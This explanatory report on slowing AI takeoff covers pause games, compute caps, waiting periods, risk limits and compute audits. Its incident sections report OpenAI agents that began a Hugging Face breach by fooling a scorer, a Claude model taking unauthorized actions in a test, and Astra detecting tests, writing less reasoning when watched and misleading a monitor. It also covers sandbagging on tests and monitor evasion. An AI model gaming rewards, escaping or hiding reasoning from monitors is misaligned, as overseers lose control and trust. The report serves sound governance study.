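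| Month of the pause | Time a secret program needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspections | Worth paying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay for them. Halving their price extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs a month to restart its program after an alarm, the agreement ends earlier, at month 14.8. A verified promise that both sides will do equally good safety research extends it to month 25.5, because the promise makes cooperation safer and so more valuable.

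Gan chose illustrative values for the scores and the price of inspections, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The finding that the available time shrinks is more robust, since it requires only growing compute and a follower that does some research of its own. In this model, an agreement that froze the number of chips would stop the available time from shrinking.

In this example, a one-in-three chance of detection makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would escape detection about two times in three. Inspections also deter cheating only if the follower believes the leader would respond. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with the 80 percent risk that a race carries in his takeoff model, a leader that discovers cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower can foresee this, so inspections don't deter cheating until about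 six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

### When a state would want to stop anyway

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a state may sometimes prefer to pause even if no one enforces it. In their game, two states each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause to make their AI safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control, which harms both states equally. If a state that paused wins, there is no such risk.

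The main quantity is C, how bad a loss of control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If C is 3, it would be three times as bad as victory is good. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both behave the same way, W the advantage of winning over losing (1 means the winner takes everything), and σ the uncertainty about whether and by whom superintelligence can be built. A state prefers to pause when its rival also pauses if

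C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1.

It prefers to pause even when its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

For two evenly matched states, L is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
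| Winner takes everything, moderate uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race, even if they expect it to end badly. Above the second, both pause. Between the two, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same, so either a joint pause or a race can be stable. Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises are similar, because each company is more willing to be careful if its rivals are.

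A developer is more likely to pause alone when it has a clear lead. Suppose the winner takes everything, uncertainty is low and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both raced. Once C is above about 1, the leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and racing only adds danger. The laggard keeps racing until C is above 3.7, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to win. When the two are nearly level, as the American companies roughly are, neither has enough of a lead to pause alone.

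Roussel and colleagues disagree with Gan less than it may seem. In Gan's example, a secret advance by one country carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and each country thinks the prize is worth that risk. If the risk were above 34 percent and nothing else changed, both countries would rather keep the pause than cheat, even without inspectors. Whether an agreement can hold without outside enforcement therefore depends on how dangerous each government believes a victory would be.

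For this reason Roussel and colleagues look at perceptions. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that governments take the danger more seriously, but still think the conditions for a moratorium are limited at present. Their game also has only one round, in which a pause is perfectly safe, so it leaves out the problem of a pause becoming harder to enforce over time.

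### Plan A and the China objection

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, proposes a detailed agreement under which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Gan's summary, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies may train models only in audited clusters. Research also becomes transparent.

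Plan A's five-year pause is far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example. His dates don't apply directly to Plan A, because his pause begins at the Automated Coder and Plan A's begins after takeoff ends, as this report defines it. But Plan A's pause would face the same pressure if chips kept accumulating, so it would need cheap inspections, a quick response or a limit on compute.

The most common objection is that China would keep developing AI. In the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, analysts tell the US government this about a slowdown by America alone. Roussel and colleagues quote a similar argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which pointed to a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Semafor doubted the leaders on both sides and compared Plan A to a fairy tale in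 which they set aside politics and greed.

The objection to a pause by America alone is strong if the pause is long and weaker if it is short, with the limit at about a year in Gan's calibration. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, especially because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Gan's model gives some support to this. Once the follower has nothing left to copy, its research proceeds at only about 13 percent of the leader's full speed. If the leader paused for three years while the follower cheated, the follower would pass it, but the leader would still complete takeoff first after restarting. That would matter little if the follower could do something decisive with its temporary lead.

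A joint agreement is meant to stop China too, so the objection doesn't apply to it in the same way. The problem is whether China would sign and whether inspectors would catch cheating. There is little evidence on whether China would sign. Amodei notes that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Semafor mentions that China's top diplomat has talked of speeding up a global organization for AI cooperation, but neither commits China to slow down.

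Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead would allow, so he sees a lone pause as a way to reach an agreement, not a substitute for one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

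A pause can send this signal because a government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to give up months of its lead. On the figures above, a six-month halt would use up about half of the time before China caught up and still leave roughly six months to change course. In Roussel and colleagues' game, such a signal could turn a race into a joint pause if both governments already prefer to pause together but distrust each other. If the Chinese government thinks winning is worth the danger, however, it would treat an American pause as a chance to catch up.

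## How could developers slow takeoff, and by how much?

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. The signers wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei, Kaplan and Pachocki signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years.

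The signers did not explain what "pacing" would involve. The Institute for Progress (IFP) objected that the word could cover many policies. The AI Futures Project takes it to mean delaying when developers in one country, or worldwide, build AI above a given capability level. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* credits several people with working out how the US might do this, including Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote *Putting Pacing Into Practice*.

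A company that finishes a model on schedule and delays only its release is not pacing, because its own researchers can use the model in the meantime. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from general release from February to June 2026, but its researchers were already using a version of it in March. Release delays do slow developers who copy released models. ChinaTalk reasons that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

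### Stopping capability work

The simplest way to pace AI is to order companies to stop improving their frontier models, including the ones they use only internally. The AI Futures Project suggests doing this by requiring a company to use all its working chips to serve outside customers. Auditors would then only have to confirm that the chips were running existing models for customers, rather than judge what counts as capability research. The group thinks the US government could impose this rule with almost no preparation.

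A company could weaken the pause by generating a large stock of training data just before the pause began. Its engineers could also keep making existing models cheaper to run. Allowing safety research during the pause would be hard, because auditors would have to distinguish it from capability research. AI development could also rebound after a long pause. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until the government can set up rules that let training resume.

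Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would still object to an indefinite pause that bound every country. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, so he would have to rely on his other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes companies can build it safely.

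### Capping compute for research

A cap on compute for capability research slows that research without ending it. In August the AI Futures Project proposed that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. In November *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed a simpler rule that limits capability research to 15 percent of compute. The limit covers experiments on algorithms and data, the production of training data, the training of stronger models, and any AI agents that help with these.

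Auditors have to check how much compute goes to each purpose. A company could try to move research outside the cap by having a customer generate training data with the company's models and then buying that data. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data.

The safety share is harder to police, because most research improves both safety and capability. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with that compute. A company that used it for capability research would then be funding work that its rivals could also use. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, and researchers would then learn less about the most advanced models. The group suggests starting with a safety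 share of about 5 percent, letting companies withhold details such as a model's architecture, and raising the share toward 25 percent once the arrangement works. Even then, the group assumes that the safety research would help capability as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research.

The government would also need to test models' capabilities to see whether the cap was slowing progress, and adjust the cap if it wasn't. A company that wanted a looser cap might train its models to do badly on these tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

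### Waiting periods

Amodei wants a law that prevents "full RSI", his term for AI that builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without people taking part in or understanding the process. To separate this from the ordinary help that companies have had from AI for years, such as code for filtering data, he proposes a speed limit. A company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing it. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially.

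In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a much longer waiting period, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. Both versions let a company sell a new model before its own researchers may use it to build the next one. This reverses the usual order and gives the public more warning. It also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's development.

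Auditors would have to decide when a model is doing AI research and make sure nobody inside the company is using the new model for it. They would also have to look for outside help. A friendly customer could use the new model, once it is on sale, to find better methods and pass them back, or the company could do its research with a rival's new model. Exemptions for testing and safety research make sense, but a company could claim them for capability work by relabeling it.

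Amodei's version has another loophole. The rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its models in steps too small to trigger it.

### Limits on risk

Because pacing is meant to reduce danger, a government could limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project describes a rule that would bar any company from creating more than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42 percent. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to permit. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

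Several outside organizations would have employee-level access to each company and estimate the risk from its plans for a coming period. The government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Each company could choose how to stay under the limit, for example by training more slowly, monitoring its agents more closely or choosing a less efficient kind of AI that people can understand better. To get a low estimate, it might also need a plan for what to do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected.

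The estimates are the weak point, because nobody can yet measure the risk of an AI takeover precisely and companies would press the assessors for low numbers. A government could also use the process to punish a company it disliked. A monthly limit also gives companies little reason to invest in research that would pay off only years later.

A safety case is a more gradual version of the same idea, in which a company must show that each step is safe before taking it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before the company releases it. Amodei wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. He would let the government block either step if the danger to the public were unacceptable.

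Such reviews are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that when outside researchers tested OpenAI's Astra, the model could detect that it was being tested about half the time, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that would be hard for a determined company to game.

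### How much time would these tools buy?

The AI Futures Project has published estimates for several of the tools:

| Measure | Assumptions | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 percent cap on compute for capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to the Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
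| Waiting period of 14 days | Applies throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The figures for the waiting periods and the training run are medians from simulations whose results varied widely. Lifland calls the assumptions for the longer waiting period generous, since Amodei's version would not cover every small improvement. Larsen and Dean call their figure for the cap a rough estimate. All four figures come from one group, whose members trust their model less for takeoff than for timelines.

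The waiting periods lengthen takeoff as well as postponing it. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the gap between the Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI grows by roughly 1.5 to 3 months, because the second milestone moves further than the first. A simplified version of the feedback loop shows why. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research speed is proportional to the capability of the models that researchers may use. If capability would grow at a rate g₀ with no waiting period, then with a wait of D months it grows at a rate g, where

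g = g₀ × e^(−gD).

The effect depends on how quickly AI was improving to begin with:

| Time for capability to double with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait | With a 9-month wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.5 months | 10.7 months |
| 2 months | 2.3 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 months |

A 75-day wait makes a slow doubling about a quarter longer and a fast one about two thirds longer, because researchers fall further behind the newest model when models improve quickly. The AI Futures Project considers this larger effect on fast doublings one of the main advantages of waiting periods. People who doubt that takeoff will be fast can accept the rule because, if they are right, it will slow development only slightly.

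The 15 percent cap gains more time because it removes most of a company's research compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, the cap cuts capability research from 64 percent of a company's compute to 15 percent, a factor of about 4.3. By Greenblatt's formula, research would go about half as fast if the amount of labor stayed the same. But AI agents also run on the capped compute. If AI did all the work and its labor fell by the same factor, research would go less than a quarter as fast. So a cap slows research more as AI does more of it.

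Growth in compute gradually offsets a cap. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 percent of it will equal the old research budget after 12.6 months. The company's research compute therefore stays about a year behind schedule permanently, which fits Larsen and Dean's estimate. If compute grew only 2.2-fold a year, returning to the old research budget would take about 22 months. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement.

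### Why delaying one training run gains so little

Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period delays dangerous capabilities much more than Anthropic's decision to start its next pretraining run at least six weeks late. During the six weeks, researchers keep looking for better methods with the help of the models they already have. When the run starts in January, it can use everything they have found since November. The company can also keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning.

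Anthropic loses the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived six weeks earlier. If the new model would make research 5 to 7 percent faster than the current one does, the company would lose 2 to 3 days of research by not having it for 42 days. The training delay happens once, while a 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff would apply to every new frontier model. The delay would matter as much as the waiting period only if Lifland's estimate were several times too low.

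Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an algorithmic overhang would also build up if a government required approval for large training runs but let companies continue their other research. A rival could steal the unused methods before the next approved run. A developer has to slow the research as well as the training run to delay dangerous AI by much.

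### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI slowed down because its agents had escaped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause training. OpenAI first shut off frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then let each kind of work resume once it was secure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI used them to test its safeguards before starting its largest planned run.

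Some of the new safeguards also slow the work permanently. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the monitored models' compute use, so those models can do about a sixth less work on the same number of chips. In November OpenAI said it had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

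Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The model had kept treating its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

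Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Each company had been reacting to past incidents and had decided for itself what to pause, when to pause it and when to resume.

The steps Anthropic announced in November were more deliberate, but outsiders cannot check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see it begin. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day waiting period. Tech Trenches does accept that Anthropic moved the run, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the prospectus presented the delay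 as a business risk, and a month later Amodei's essay presented it as a safety measure.

Even an unverified waiting period has some value as practice. Anthropic will find out how often its researchers want to break the rule, and how hard it is to separate capability work from safety work. Lifland supports the experiment partly for this reason. But a 14-day rule at one company will have less effect than his estimate suggests if a rival without such a rule takes the lead.

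*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that American courts could treat a deal between competitors to slow development as an illegal agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing legal protection for joint research covers only part of what the companies would need, so they would probably have to involve the government. A company that adopts a waiting period or a cap by itself avoids this legal risk but has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

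### Checking what a company does with its chips

Anthropic has begun to publish some of the information that outsiders would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute. Safety work received 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in one week of July, but its share was 12 percent for the research that AI carried out, Mint reports. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*.

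Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the company's prospectus that at least 66 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. At most 27 percent went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44 percent a year earlier. If 94 percent of the spending on training, research and internal use was for capability research, that research took up roughly 62 percent of all compute spending. This is only an approximation, since it combines six months of spending with a single week of computing time. But it suggests that a 15 percent cap would make Anthropic cut its capability research to about a quarter of its current size.

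The cut might not hurt the company's income at first. Anthropic says customers consistently want more compute than it has, and it earned $16.3 billion in six months from serving models, which cost it $2.4 billion. It could sell much of the capacity that the cap freed, though probably at lower prices. It could lose business later if rivals without a cap build better models. Each frontier company would therefore find a cap much easier to accept if it covered all of them.

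To enforce a cap, someone has to check the companies' numbers. Lifland and his colleagues propose verified compute allocation disclosures, in which each company regularly reports how it uses its compute and an independent auditor confirms the report. Larsen and Dean describe how a company would produce one:

1. It logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, which model and data it used, how long it took and whether the results feed into training.
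2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.
3. It sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, using both AI and human reviewers, and counts a job as capability research if it helps capability at all.
4. It estimates how many chips are idle because they are spares, broken or not yet in service.
5. It publishes the share of compute that goes to each use.

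In one example, a company reports using 64 percent of its computing capacity for capability research, 19 percent for customers, 4 percent for detecting misuse and 4 percent for other research, with 7 percent idle. Auditors then have to confirm that the logged jobs are what the company says they are, and that it has no other chips. A dishonest company could mislabel its jobs or do forbidden work in a data center the auditors don't know about.

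Hidden chips would also undermine almost every other tool. A company could use them to run a new model during its waiting period, start a training run without approval or turn off a required monitoring system. Lifland argues that nearly all pacing proposals therefore depend on these disclosures, even those that do not mention compute. The only exceptions are drastic measures such as shutting down the chips.

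The disclosures let a company prove to its rivals that it has slowed down, which may make them more willing to follow, but they don't slow AI by themselves. The AI Futures Project thinks that within the US, auditors working inside the companies could do most of the checking, with heavy penalties for cheating and legal protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic already plans to have its outside evaluators monitor figures like the ones it has published. Larsen and Dean released their proposal quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

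### Safety cases or compute caps?

In August the AI Futures Project thought a limit on risk would be the best form of pacing if the government could run it well. A fixed cap on compute adds most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, although the group thinks extra time is worth more later in takeoff. Companies also get no credit under a cap for using safer methods. If a company catches a model trying to shape its successor's goals, the most useful response is to stop using that model until the company can prevent this. A cap doesn't require the company to do so, but an assessor could refuse to approve any further work until it did.

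By December, Lifland was arguing that safety cases are the wrong basis for pacing right now, and that caps are more promising. Amodei prefers to block models that reach a given level of capability before their safety and security have caught up. The August proposal had already given several reasons to doubt that such a system would work. It needs competent assessors whom the government will listen to, and assembling them takes time. Its decisions are matters of judgment, so bias is hard to prove. A cap is the same number for every company, and auditors can check whether a company has exceeded it.

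The Astra tests support Lifland's position for now. When testers cannot tell whether a model is safe, a strict assessor has to stop the company and a lenient one has to trust it, so the result depends mainly on the assessor. A cap slows research whoever the assessor is. But it would also slow a company that had made its models safe, and a company that had not made them safe could still build something dangerous with 15 percent of its compute.

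A government could combine caps with safety cases by applying a cap by default and letting companies exceed it only if they made a strong safety case. Progress would then stay slower when safety was uncertain, and the government wouldn't have to guess. Safety cases also need some of the same verification methods as caps, because a rule that stops a company from training is useless unless someone can check that the company has stopped.

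### Slowing down only past a threshold

IFP proposes that the government prepare now but slow AI research only if it becomes dangerous. Experts would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, developing new applications, or researching how to make AI safer and society better able to withstand it.

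This approach could appeal to people who disagree about takeoff. Someone who thinks automation will barely speed up AI progress can accept a strict threshold because they don't expect anyone to reach it. IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster under this approach than it does today. It also warns that if the government makes no plans and something goes badly wrong, frightened politicians may choose a cruder policy, such as a ban on new data centers.

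The approach depends on noticing that a company has crossed a threshold soon enough to act. If the government had set the threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic would not have been enough to settle whether the company had reached it. A waiting period also has little effect unless AI is speeding up research, but no one has to measure the speed-up first.

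Much of IFP's plan would make any form of pacing easier. It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, and a data center built so that outsiders can verify everything that happens in it. The AI Futures Project would go further and have companies try out actual pacing rules, beginning with a requirement to devote 5 to 20 percent of their compute to safety research. Its members disagree about whether to slow AI sharply today, but they all want a moderate trial now so that governments and companies can learn how. They are confident that strong pacing should begin by about the time of the Automated Coder, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. If a government waits until everyone agrees that this milestone has arrived, AI may already have passed more dangerous ones.

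## Can developers make takeoff safer by choosing what to build first?

A compute cap or a waiting period slows all of a company's research. A developer could instead keep its overall pace and change the order in which AI gains abilities, so that it becomes good at safety research and defense before it can automate AI development.

Suppose AI is on course to automate AI research in January 2029 but won't be good at safety research until July 2029. AI would then speed up capability research for six months before it could do the same for safety research. If extra work brought the safety abilities forward by eight months, to November 2028, safety research would have a two-month head start, even if takeoff were no slower.

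The idea goes back to Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which called it differential technological development. Bostrom thought people probably couldn't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, such as vaccines against biological weapons. A technology that helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security. Bostrom also used the principle to argue for developing superintelligence early, because it could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The principle can therefore favor faster AI if another technology seems more dangerous.

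*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea for governments, funders and companies. Besides defensive technologies, it recommends advancing safety technologies, which make a risky technology less dangerous, and substitutes, which do the same job with less risk. It cites low-emission energy as a substitute that people have deliberately brought forward. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change its timing. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible.

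### Christiano's case for language-model agents

In 2023 Paul Christiano argued that progress on language-model agents, in effect a substitute technology within AI, might be neutral for safety or even good. These agents are programs in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, often using tools such as a web browser. Christiano was mainly defending the publication of information about what models can do. He guessed that publishing it did 5 to 10 times as much good as harm. He made the point about agents in response to one worry, that the information would help people build better ones.

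The agents of 2023, such as AutoGPT, split a task into pieces that a person could understand. At each step, the model did roughly what it expected a person to approve of, and people could read the steps and intervene. Better agent design would also let developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model, which Christiano thought was less likely to deceive them. The alternative was end-to-end training, in which developers reward a whole system for its results and let it work out how to get them.

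He also applied his overhang argument to agents. If companies spent billions of dollars on bigger models but only millions on agents, it might be better to use up the easy improvements in agents early. Even so, Christiano was only tentatively positive about faster progress on agents, because it would also attract investment to AI in general. He said he would hesitate to speed up that progress on purpose.

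Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that agents would stay readable. He expected developers to train them end to end in complicated environments, and expected their written reasoning to become less faithful as they learned to do more of their reasoning internally. Christiano thought end-to-end training would add little. He predicted that models would keep reasoning in steps that people could at least superficially follow, and would keep using tools made for people.

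### How readable are agents now?

Habryka and Christiano were each partly right. Reinforcement learning made a big difference, as Habryka expected: OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o with about the same pretraining loss. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), developers commonly reward models for answers that can be checked automatically. Christiano had preferred to have an overseer judge each action without regard to its results, which gives a model less reason to cheat. He had also thought agents might become as useful as people before showing any serious reward hacking (cheating to get a high score), but the Hugging Face attack began with agents trying to fool a scorer.

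But those agents still did much of their reasoning in text, and METR's investigators learned a lot about their motives by reading it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its system for monitoring this reasoning would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

Researchers already knew that readable reasoning might not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose coauthors came from several rival companies, called it "a new and fragile opportunity". In March 2026 it still looked fairly secure. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models to follow odd rules while reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" when working through a genetics question. Most models succeeded less than 10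 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning made them worse. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide a plan.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in tests with moderately long reasoning, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning at all. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing anything down first. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its strongest models. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible.

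Reading a model's reasoning can make a monitor less accurate. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19 percent of the violations, but 51 percent when it could also read the full reasoning. Apparently, a plausible explanation can lead a monitor to dismiss a violation it would otherwise have flagged. OpenAI did not say how many records this comparison used, and two models from the same family may share blind spots. Other researchers have found cases where the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor would otherwise have missed.

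Models are becoming harder to monitor partly because of choices developers make. Inc. Russia reports OpenAI research showing that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more compute, so a company that chose it would pay more for every query. A model's design can also affect how easy it is to monitor. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. They want companies to regularly publish measurements of how well people can monitor their models, partly so that each company can see whether its rivals are also bearing the cost. But OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and still released it.

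Christiano's argument about overhang no longer gives much reason to advance agents, because developers already invest heavily in them. Nobody can tell whether earlier investment in agents slowed later progress, as he expected it would. But agents became the main way to automate AI research, so a technology that looked like a safer substitute in 2023 can also speed up takeoff.

### Tools for safety, forecasting and defense

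Developers can also choose which uses of AI to advance, whatever kind of model they build. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up three kinds of tools:

| Purpose | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding what is coming | Forecasting, fact-checking |
| Helping groups cooperate | Negotiation, checking that countries keep a treaty |
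| Reducing particular dangers | Automated safety research, computer security, detecting new pathogens |

A group that wants one of these tools sooner can collect training data for it, write tests that developers can use as targets, or persuade companies to give it compute. For example, a record of past mistakes could help train an AI adviser to warn officials when they are about to repeat one. Better interfaces also help, because a capable tool is useful only if the people who need it adopt it.

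Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think the most obviously profitable tools can be brought forward by only a few weeks or months, because companies are already rushing to build them. Neglected tools could be brought forward by many months or even years. Even a small speedup can matter a lot during takeoff, when AI may improve much more in a month than it does now.

Speeding up a useful tool also requires less agreement than holding back a dangerous one, which is an advantage over most proposals for pacing. Anyone can start building a forecasting system, but if one company gives up a profitable ability, another may supply it. The gains may not last, though. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that the market might soon have produced the same tool anyway, or that a new generation of models may make it obsolete. They suggest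 investing in good data, which should outlast any one model. Some tools could also do harm, for example by helping a small group seize power.

In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given people's precautions, can't yet take control from humanity. Building better defenses first would widen the sweet spot. But it may not exist, or AI may pass through it too fast for anyone to use it.

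Carlsmith worries that the abilities needed for safety work will arrive much later than those needed to automate AI development. One reason to expect this is that much safety work has no automatic score for developers to train on. Forecasting is more promising because, as Carlsmith points out, it gives concrete, numerical feedback that developers can use to train and judge a model.

### Coding as a test case

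Coding ability shows how hard it is to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Customers pay for it, safety researchers use it to run experiments, and AI developers use it to build the next model. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers benefit from the same coding and engineering tools as everyone else in machine learning.

Coding ability could still help one side more than the other. Kwa's formula for researchers' output, from his estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, gives a rough idea. Suppose capability researchers spent half their time coding before AI, as Kwa assumed, and safety researchers spent 30 percent, an invented figure for work that needs more judgment. If AI lets both groups produce eight times as much code and doesn't help with anything else, their output grows by

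capability research: 8^0.5 = 2.83 times

safety research: 8^0.3 = 1.87 times.

To keep up, safety research would need about 50% more people, or AI tools that let its researchers do 1.8 times as much of their other work. If safety research involved more coding than capability research, safety research would have the advantage instead.

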